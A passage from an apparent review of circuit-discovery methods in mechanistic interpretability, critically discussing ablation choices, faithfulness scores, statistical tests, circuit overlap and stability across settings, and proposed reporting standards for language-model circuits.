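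Even a model with a known algorithm can have two correct circuits. In the Tracr model that tracks the proportion of "x" tokens, one edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but graded the results against the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead graded against the edges needed under resample ablation, and made every method ablate edges, ACDC and the two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines an optimal circuit only when the researcher also specifies an ablation and a metric.

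### Testing a finished circuit

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed statistical tests for a circuit that researchers have already found. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
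- **Independence:** with the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's performance should have no relation to the full model's performance from prompt to prompt.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
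| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. To pass, a circuit must beat the model on roughly 40% to 60% of prompts, but the IOI circuit did so on 24% and the other three circuits from trained models on 3% to 10%. A circuit slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail as badly as a useless one. The independence test is too lenient, because a circuit passes if the test finds no relation. This is more likely with fewer prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real relation.

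The circuits did better on more flexible tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could still remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little or no loss of faithfulness. As *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out about its own significance test, rejecting a null hypothesis does not establish that a set of components is minimal or unique.

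Shi and colleagues suggest that the minimality test could provide a principled way to set ACDC's threshold τ. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change in score, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. For each edge in the original circuit, it then estimates the share of these changes that are smaller than the effect of removing that edge. It flags the edge as unnecessary only if this share is clearly below 90%, so edges in doubt stay. Setting τ this way would base it on the effects of edges that presumably don't matter.

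This would improve on choosing τ by eye, but the result would still depend on the ablation, the score and the 90% level. For the docstring circuit, the random edges had almost no effect, so an edge could pass with only a tiny effect, and the researchers could remove some edges from this supposedly minimal circuit without reducing faithfulness. The paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

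### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, so neither had the advantage of more edges. Four of their tasks use language models: IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and completing acronyms. Ten more use small models that researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Each circuit received two measurements:

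- F, its faithfulness, is the negative of its KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, so higher is better.
- Q, its held-out behaviour, is the share of its answers that match the model's on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of completions that give a valid later year. Q always uses resample ablation.

Call the circuit with the higher Q in a pair B, for better, and the other W, for worse. The score misranks the pair if

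Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits themselves, without any search algorithm. They took each known circuit and swapped some of its edges for edges outside it, from a single edge up to 75% of the total. (For acronyms, they swapped heads.) They then calculated F with three types of ablation, keeping Q the same. The table gives the share of pairs of altered circuits that F misranked:

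| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs, so on Greater-Than the score was a good guide to Q with resample ablation and no guide with zero ablation. In the pairs it misranked with zero ablation, the circuit with the better score had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Mean ablation did worse than zero ablation on IOI but much better on Greater-Than, so neither is more reliable on every task.

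The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. Geng and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds per task, extracted circuits of the same size as the known one, and compared circuits from the same method. These are the misranking rates on the four language-model tasks:

| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
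| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resample ablation, the rates were 13.2% to 24.4%, well above those in the first experiment. This is probably because the first experiment included badly damaged circuits, which are easy to tell from good ones, while repeated runs of one method give circuits of similar quality. Changing the metric did not help much. With resample ablation, the overall rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

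### How serious the errors are

Geng and colleagues counted a pair as misranked no matter how small the difference in Q was. They ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, Q is calculated from 300 answers and each answer accounts for 0.33 points. With resample ablation, the median loss among misranked pairs from the discovery methods was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Another sample of prompts could easily reverse a difference that small.

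| Ablation used for F | Pairs misranked | Median loss in Q | Misranked pairs losing 5 points or more | As a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 18.0% | 0.67 points | 36 of 959 | 0.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 points | 136 of 1,467 | 2.6% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 points | 506 of 2,192 | 9.5% |

A researcher who chose between two such circuits by their KL divergence under resample ablation would therefore rarely pick one that was much worse by this measure. With zero ablation, about one choice in ten would be worse than the alternative by at least five points.

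Q is also not a neutral standard. It depends only on which answer comes first, whereas KL divergence compares all the probabilities. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to two possible answers. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. The first has a KL divergence of 0.007 but the wrong answer, and the second has a divergence of 0.69 but the right one. Q ranks the second circuit higher, F ranks the first higher, and F's ranking is not obviously wrong.

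The results for mean and zero ablation have another problem, because Q always uses resample ablation. On Greater-Than, the rate of 53.4% shows that a score with zero ablation and a test with resample ablation order the circuits very differently, but not which order is right. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a year at all might prefer zero ablation, and could just as well judge resampling against it. The misrankings in which F and Q both use resample ablation are better evidence against the score, but they also have the smallest losses.

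### How replaced signals affect the circuit

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to what they call context distortion. An ablation test replaces the signals on edges outside the circuit, but some of those edges lead into components that the circuit keeps, so these components receive inputs that they would not receive in the intact model. For example, suppose a head in the circuit multiplies a signal from inside the circuit by one from outside it, and the outside signal is 1 on every task prompt. Resample ablation leaves the head's output unchanged, but zero ablation sets it to zero. A circuit that relies on this head will score badly with zero ablation even if the head performs the same function on every prompt in the intact model.

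Shi and colleagues had found a possible sign of the same effect. On IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the whole model with values from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. A mixture of clean and corrupted signals may disrupt the model more than a consistent set of corrupted ones.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that F had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a discovery method, and in the other 47, one of the two was the known circuit. For each pair, they used this procedure:

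1. Group the edges outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
2. Choose some of these groups at random and give their edges the signals they carry in the intact model. Leave the other replacements as they were.
3. Calculate F again for both circuits, and check whether it now favours the one with the higher original Q.
4. If it does, check the same groups on the held-out prompts.

They restored randomly chosen groups at five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%, with ten random choices at each level. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

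These results show that F can depend heavily on a few signals from outside the circuit. They are weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original errors, because each pair had up to 50 chances to change order and Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls. If each restoration were equally likely to put either circuit first, ten independent tries would produce at least one correction 99.9% of the time. Running the same search on pairs that F ranked correctly would show how often restoring signals reverses a correct ranking. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit cannot compute itself, so the procedure does not provide a better faithfulness score.

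### What a floor leaves to the researcher

In a sweep, the size that a floor selects is

n* = the smallest n for which F(Cₙ) ≥ f

where Cₙ is the circuit with n edges and f is the floor. Calculating F requires an ablation, a metric and a way of averaging, and f is the researcher's own tolerance for error. Changing any of these can change n*.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows how much the tolerance matters. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text. One had ordinary training, while the other also learned to cope with deliberate disturbances to its token vectors. Both still chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts. Elimadi ranked each model's edges with EAP-IG and recorded the first size tested that reached each level of faithfulness:

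| Logit difference recovered | Edges, ordinary model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Raising the faithfulness floor from 85% to 95% takes the ordinary model's circuit from 1,000 edges to about half of the graph. The comparison between the models also depends on the floor. The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two are the same size at 80% and 85%, and the robust model's circuit is an eighth the size of the ordinary model's at 95%. The ties may be due to the coarse grid of circuit sizes. Because the comparison changes with the floor, Elimadi reports results at several floors, and does not count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit, although other studies accept 80%.

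With a minimum faithfulness score, researchers therefore choose the test and its tolerance arbitrarily instead of the circuit's size. This is some progress, because a reader can judge whether recovering 85% of a logit difference is enough for a given purpose, whereas a threshold of τ = 0.0575 means little on its own. But two researchers who both report "85% faithful" have used the same standard only if their ablations and metrics also match. In the multiverse analysis described earlier, circuits chosen by performance thresholds ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges.

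A floor with no upper limit also accepts a circuit that recovers 150% of the logit difference, which behaves less like the model than one that recovers 90%. And a high score shows only that the circuit can do the task. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a second measure, kill, for how much the model's performance falls when researchers ablate the circuit. A circuit consisting of one of two edges that back each other up can be perfectly faithful, but ablating it from the full model changes nothing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also tests circuits both ways.

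A minimum faithfulness score is more useful for rejecting bad circuits than for choosing among good ones. In Geng and colleagues' first experiment, which used resample ablation on IOI, circuits with one edge swapped wrongly scored better than the original in 5 of 30 cases. With 20% or more of the edges swapped, this happened in none of 90 cases. The circuits with 20% swapped matched the model's answers on 66% of prompts, compared with 99% for the original. But this only works if the ablation suits the task. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, 26 of 30 circuits with half their edges swapped scored better than the original, although they were right far less often.

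Comparing a circuit with random ones is an easier test to pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits, and each outscored 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Requiring at least 80% agreement with the model's answers would be stricter. It would have excluded the failing subject–verb agreement circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B.

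## Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues warned of this in 2024 and recommended comparing the circuits' faithfulness instead. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests later supported the warning.

Two circuits may give the same answers by different steps. For example, a network could compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is true, in two ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" holds. Both methods give the same answer on every input, so comparing answers can't tell them apart. Most tests of circuits compare only answers, but a claim about a mechanism is usually about the steps.

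### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained XOR networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each of its subgraphs with the rest of the network removed and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subgraphs that made no errors.

They then tried to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when only B is true, 0.6 when only A is true, and 0.9 when both are true. If values above 0.3 count as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. A cutoff of 0.75 makes it an AND gate, and 0.55 makes it a copy of A. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

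They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed those values in the network and checked whether its output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

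A circuit counted as perfect if it made no errors. It did not have to be minimal or pass any other test, so adding a useless neuron to a perfect circuit can give another one, which inflates the total. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they passed a test that intervened on the network. XOR also puts few constraints on a circuit because it has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

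### Circuits trained to avoid each other

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, a learned-mask method that sets removed edges to zero, so its circuits have to work without any signals from the rest of the model. The method also trains the mask so that the model fails at the task once the circuit is removed. After finding one circuit, R, they trained another with an extra charge for reusing R's edges:

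loss = task error + λₛ · size + λ_c · performance without the circuit + λₒ · overlap with R

On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the correct name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 0.041. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits had overlaps of 0.05 to 0.11 and accuracies of 91% to 100%.

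They conclude that a model has several mechanisms for one task, all active during normal operation. Their own ablations make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working. Both circuits may depend on some of the 96 edges they share.

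In a further experiment that supports this, Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and got circuits with an average of 929 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. They call this overlap negligible, but 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and these 11 recurred even though the search explicitly penalized reusing edges. With everything else set to zero, these 11 edges were enough for the model to choose the correct name more than 90% of the time.

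Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had listed this head among those that lower the model's preference for the correct name. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's query or key, which determine where it attends. If it attends evenly and lowers the score of every name it attends to, the score for "John" would fall more than the score for "Mary", because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. The circuit would then get the right answer without the S-inhibition step that steers the full model away from "John", so it would be a poor description of how the model does the task.

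Whether these three edges were essential depended on the prompts. Without them, the 20 circuits had an average accuracy of 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80% accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues searched separately for each order of the two opening names, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three. In the full model, removing any one of the edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The small effect of removing one edge is surprising for a single path, which should stop working when any link is cut.

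There are also fewer alternative circuits when they must reproduce more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two losses. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064 when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Their theoretical argument is that edges add their effects to the output, so different sets of edges can have the same total effect. For example, two edges that contribute 0.3 and 0.2 could replace one that contributes 0.5. If the logit of the model's top answer leads by at least γ and a circuit changes every logit by at most δ, that answer still leads by at least γ − 2δ. With γ = 3 and δ = 1, the lead is at least 1, so the answer stays the same. The theorem explains why two sets with little overlap and matching effects would give the same answers, but it assumes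 that such sets exist. The evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

### Components that appear in every circuit

If edges change from run to run, researchers may prefer to rely on the components that keep appearing. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether those components are specific to a task, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as all units kept for at least half of the prompts.

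When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit, so the components were consistent across prompts. They were not specific to the task, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating a different task's circuit. When the units were single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy far more than ablating a different task's, but the task circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit.

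Li and Subramani ran a second scoring method, relevance patching, which uses the relevance propagation described earlier in place of gradients. The two methods' component-level circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. By overlap alone, a circuit for addition would have more in common with a circuit for IOI than with another circuit for addition.

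Much of the overlap between the EAP-IG circuits consists of MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. A component can appear in every circuit because the model relies on it for almost every task. Overlap in these components is therefore not evidence that researchers have found the mechanism for a specific task.

### Testing circuits on each other's inputs

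Bayat Makou and colleagues compared what circuits do as well as which edges they contain. For the copying task described earlier, they sorted words into four bands by how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training data. Each band was one condition, and a fifth, control condition drew words from all four. The model has to copy a word in every condition, so it has no obvious need for a different mechanism. They ran ACDC on three separately generated datasets per condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. Within each model, they used the same threshold for all conditions.

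Most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency bands would have appeared without any change in word frequency. The average overlap between circuits for different bands fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits for the same band, found on different datasets, had overlaps of 0.79 to 0.39, only 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

The differences between circuits had little effect on performance. A circuit tested on another dataset from its own band kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy. This held even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own band and 86% to 95% on the other bands.

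One gap is larger than these averages. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found on the rarer words averaged about 83% there. The rare-word circuits scored 92.1% on common words, slightly better than the common-word circuits themselves. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits having more edges. That is plausible, but it means that some circuits can replace others without the reverse being true.

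Edges that appeared in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. Backup edges could explain why adding these edges helped so much. If each circuit keeps one of two interchangeable edges, neither may appear in all five circuits, but one of them must appear in at least three.

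This majority core can be nearly as large as a full circuit. In a replication on subject–verb agreement, the majority cores had 28 to 367 edges depending on the model, and the circuits averaged 30 to 386. The core is better understood as a typical circuit made of frequently chosen edges than as a small kernel inside every circuit. The circuits in the replication also transferred well between bands. In only one of the five models did circuits do reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

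Another of their tests may be less informative than it looks. They report that adding the edges unique to one band to the strict core helps the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helps that band. But in every model, the reported gain matches the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. This suggests that the test added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, not just those unique to one band. If so, it repeats the transfer test on whole circuits.

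They tested the steps more directly by taking the residual stream vector from a prompt in one band and inserting it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time, almost regardless of whether the two prompts came from the same band. However, these results come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model. By then, the vector may already contain the answer, so the swap shows that the bands store the answer in the same form but not that they compute it the same way.

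### Neighbouring thresholds

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose each model's τ from the 11-value sweep described earlier. To check whether their conclusion depended on that choice, they then tested the circuit from the control condition at the next lower and next higher thresholds. Transfer here is the circuit's average accuracy on the four frequency bands divided by its accuracy on the control condition.

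| Pythia model | Edges at lower τ | Edges at chosen τ | Edges at higher τ | Transfer at lower τ | Transfer at chosen τ | Transfer at higher τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 590 | 436 | 295 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| 160M | 2,138 | 1,396 | 904 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| 410M | 5,949 | 3,444 | 2,073 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| 1B | 1,425 | 939 | 551 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.919 |
| 1.4B | 3,770 | 2,097 | 1,197 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.880 |

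Circuit size changes by a factor of two to three between the lowest and highest of the three thresholds, but transfer stays within 5.5 percentage points of its value at the chosen threshold. The finding that circuits work across frequency bands therefore does not depend on the exact value of τ, at least over this range.

The result is weaker evidence of whether the three circuits for a model do the same thing. Transfer is a ratio, so a circuit whose accuracy fell from 90% to 45% in every condition would still score 1. The check also covers only three of the 11 thresholds. The core described above is shared between input conditions at one threshold, so it is not evidence that the same edges would remain across a wider range of thresholds.

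### A task with two known mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where the transfer test should fail, since a test that never fails would be useless. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorized.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used ablation to check that the rules depended on different parts of the model. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized table, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged the table but not copying.

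ACDC's circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly between datasets. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and their accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 58% (chance is 50%) when tested on the other rule. ACDC can therefore tell two mechanisms apart when they differ this much.

The control is an easy case because its two rules require different answers and rely on different components, one on attention and the other on MLP blocks. It does not show that the method could distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers, like the two ways of computing XOR. Any two perfect XOR circuits would pass a transfer test, even if their intermediate steps differed. Failure to transfer is therefore good evidence that two circuits differ in function, but successful transfer is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism.

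### Scoring components or edges

Whether two circuits appear equivalent also depends on how much of the model the test leaves intact. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry clean signals. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block has 408 outgoing edges, so if a circuit included just one of them, this kind of test would keep the other 407 as well.

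Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the strict core's accuracy was 12% to 62% with only the selected edges and 51% to 99% with all outgoing edges. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. The strict core lacks many of the edges in a full circuit, so including all outgoing edges would usually inflate a full circuit's accuracy less.

Component-level scoring hides both missing edges and differences between circuits. Two circuits that connect the same heads differently get identical scores, because the test fills in the same outgoing edges for both. A high score supports a claim about which components matter, but does not test how they are connected.

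### Agreement on individual prompts

Mahale argues that the circuits from the IOI multiverse are not interchangeable. For each pair of circuits, Mahale compared whether they were right or wrong on each prompt. The verdicts matched 60.3% of the time. Some matches happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, which implies chance agreement of about 59.7%. The circuits tended to get a similar share of the prompts right, but apparently not the same ones.

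The two studies compared different kinds of circuits, which could explain why this result seems to contradict those from the Pythia models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and one type of ablation for their main comparison, and all but two of their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's multiverse varied both and included many circuits that can't be expected to agree because they performed near chance.

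However, kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, even for circuits that were right on 95% of prompts, so weak circuits do not fully explain the low values.

Differences in prompts may explain the rest. In the multiverse, the random seed determines which prompts are sampled, and Mahale does not state that the comparison was limited to circuits tested on the same prompts. If it paired verdicts by their position in each circuit's list, many pairs were about unrelated sentences. Kappa would then be close to zero even for two copies of the same circuit.

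If the specifications were spread evenly across five seeds and two prompt variants, only about one pair in ten would have the same seed and variant. If kappa were zero for all the other pairs, an average of 0.015 would correspond to about 0.15 for the matched pairs. This is a rough estimate of how much mismatched prompts could lower the average.

The Pythia study gives some support for this explanation. Mahale took the agreement measures from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found a kappa near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. It would be strange for circuits from the same band to agree less. Two circuits from the same band always came from different datasets, each with its own test prompts, while circuits from different bands could be tested on the same prompts. The near-zero value therefore probably comes from comparing different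 prompts, since these same circuits transferred between datasets with almost no loss.

When accuracy is high, a few errors can also change kappa a lot. Suppose two circuits each make 10 errors on the same 200 prompts. If they share one error, they agree on 91% of prompts and kappa is 0.05. If they share five, they agree on 95% and kappa is 0.47. In both cases, both circuits are right on at least 90% of the prompts. A low kappa between accurate circuits therefore means that they make different mistakes, but they may still compute most answers in the same way.

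The two studies therefore do not clearly conflict. Testing Mahale's conclusion would require recalculating kappa for accurate circuits with the same seed and prompt variant. But even the Pythia models' kappa values of 0.15 to 0.27 are low, so those circuits are more interchangeable in their average accuracy than in their answers to particular prompts. The main transfer tests also used only ACDC, so they can't show that accurate circuits from different methods would be interchangeable.

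### Which claims survive a change of settings

Claims about the function of a group of components have the best support. In the Pythia models, the strict core contained a disproportionate number of the heads that perform the known steps of copying. In the largest model, it included all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied. The core's edges were also fairly stable. Between 57% and 82% of them appeared for all three datasets, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition. A researcher who concluded that the model copies by using these heads would probably reach the same conclusion with a different dataset or word frequency.

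The evidence that a core remains when the threshold changes is weaker. Circuits cut from the same ranking automatically share a core, but with ACDC or a learned mask, researchers have to check for one. They also need to compare the core with circuits for other tasks, because Li and Subramani found that shared components can be important for nearly everything the model does.

A less detailed claim is not always more stable. Mahale's layer bands, for example, still varied between circuits of the same size. A layer band depends on where the selected edges lie, whereas researchers can test a head's role by observing what it attends to and what happens when they ablate it.

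The exact list of edges is much less likely to stay the same. In the four larger Pythia models, 52% to 79% of the edges found for a frequency band were missing from at least one of that band's three circuits. Each of these is a circuit for copying, but it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the only one.

Claims that a component is not involved are the least secure. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI with τ fixed at 0.00398 and changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges. Across all runs, 608 edges appeared at least once, but only 174 appeared every time. An average run left out about 255 edges that ACDC kept in another run at the same threshold. To show that the model does not need a component, a researcher would have to ablate it together with anything that could replace it, and a single circuit does not identify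 those replacements.

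## Proposed reporting standards and what each would catch

A reader who sees a circuit found with only one setting cannot tell which of its edges another setting would have kept. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom publish uncertainty estimates with their circuits, so they propose a measure of stability. Others have proposed a rule for counting how many analyses agree, a score for each edge, a mathematical guarantee, and shared guidelines.

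### A minimum overlap between resamples

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and reporting the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and ask researchers whose circuit scores below that to add a caveat about its structure. They also ask researchers to report how much the circuit's error rate varies between resamples.

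Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. In the bootstrap results from Méloux and colleagues listed earlier, only the single-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached that overlap. The learned masks of Bhaskar and colleagues would also fall short, since they had overlaps of 0.5 to 0.7 when only the random seed changed.

A minimum overlap of 0.8 is harder for small circuits to meet than for large ones. Two nine-edge circuits that differ by one swapped edge have an overlap of exactly 0.8, so any smaller circuit fails after a single swap. Large circuits can pass by chance, since two random selections of 90% of a model's edges have an overlap of 0.82.

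The bar also doesn't work for comparing thresholds, because the overlap between nested circuits falls below 0.8 once the larger one has more than 1.25 times as many edges. In the Pythia sweep of Bayat Makou and colleagues, raising τ by one step near the chosen value made ACDC's circuit 26% to 44% smaller. Even if each smaller circuit had been nested in the larger one, the overlaps would have been 0.56 to 0.74. Measuring the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one avoids this problem.

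Méloux and colleagues recommend a separate sensitivity analysis for settings, with no pass mark. Researchers would vary the settings and the strength of the corruption, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under some of them. This would catch failures that resampling cannot, such as the near-total change in the Greater-Than circuit when the averaging rule switched from a sum to a median.

Neither recommendation guarantees that a stable circuit works. If a circuit is wrong on about 80% of prompts in every resample, its error rate varies little, which can look reassuring. Researchers should therefore report the error rate as well as its variation.

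### Counting how many analyses agree

Mahale's multiverse follows a method from psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned in 2011 that analysts who keep their choices hidden can make almost anything look significant. Steegen and colleagues proposed the multiverse analysis in 2016, and Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson later introduced the specification curve, a chart that shows the results in order in its upper panel and marks the choices behind each one in its lower panel. If all the high results come from one choice of metric, its marks bunch together beneath them.

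In Mahale's version of the chart, the results are written claims, and each claim forms a step as wide as its share of the specifications. If π* is the share of the commonest claim and α is the tolerance for disagreement, Mahale calls a claim "filable", or fit to file with a regulator, when

π* ≥ 1 − α

The protocol has five steps:

1. List the analysis choices and the defensible options for each, with a citation for every option.
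2. Publish a fixed program that turns a circuit into a claim. It must not be a language model, whose wording could vary.
3. Run the specifications and calculate π* and the flip rate.
4. Compare π* with 1 − α.
5. Report both figures, along with the share of runs discarded under each option and a breakdown by group, such as circuit size.

With this rule, a regulator does not have to decide which metric or ablation is right. On the IOI task, the most common claim was that the behaviour comes from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. Its share was 41%, about half of the 80% that Mahale's loosest tolerance requires. The second most common claim, with 28%, was that the behaviour comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers. Someone who read a single analysis would have seen only one of these contradictory claims.

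The result depends on which specifications the analyst declares. All 2,067 of Mahale's circuits with 10,000 edges gave the same claim, which the counts imply was the early-layer one. If a second analyst considered circuits that large useless and excluded them, the early-layer claim's share would fall to 19%, and the late-layer claim would become the most common, at 39%.

An analyst could also manipulate the share. If four of ten specifications support a claim, its share is 40%. Adding 40 slight variants of those four raises it to 44 out of 50, or 88%, which passes at a tolerance of 20%. Requiring a citation for every option makes this harder. So does fixing the list before the first run, as Mahale did.

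A vaguer claim passes more easily. Mahale's coarsest version allowed only two statements, and the more common one had a 73% share. A program that always produced the same statement would score 100%.

Agreement is also not evidence that a claim is true, because analysts who share a flawed method could agree completely and still be wrong. In Mahale's control, random sets of 1,000 edges or more all gave the same claim, because sets that large touch every component in the model. The discovered circuits did agree more often than random sets of the same size, with a flip rate of 0.27 compared with 0.42, so they carry some information.

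Discarded runs can also bias the share. Mahale's threshold rule discarded 78% of the specifications that used one metric and only 0.3% of those that used another. The second metric went from a quarter of the planned specifications to 52% of the surviving ones.

### A frequency for each edge

Mahale's rule gives one number for a whole claim, while Parekh's inclusion frequencies show which edges cause the differences between settings. Parekh calls an edge "core" if every setting keeps it, "contingent" if at least half do, and "noise" otherwise.

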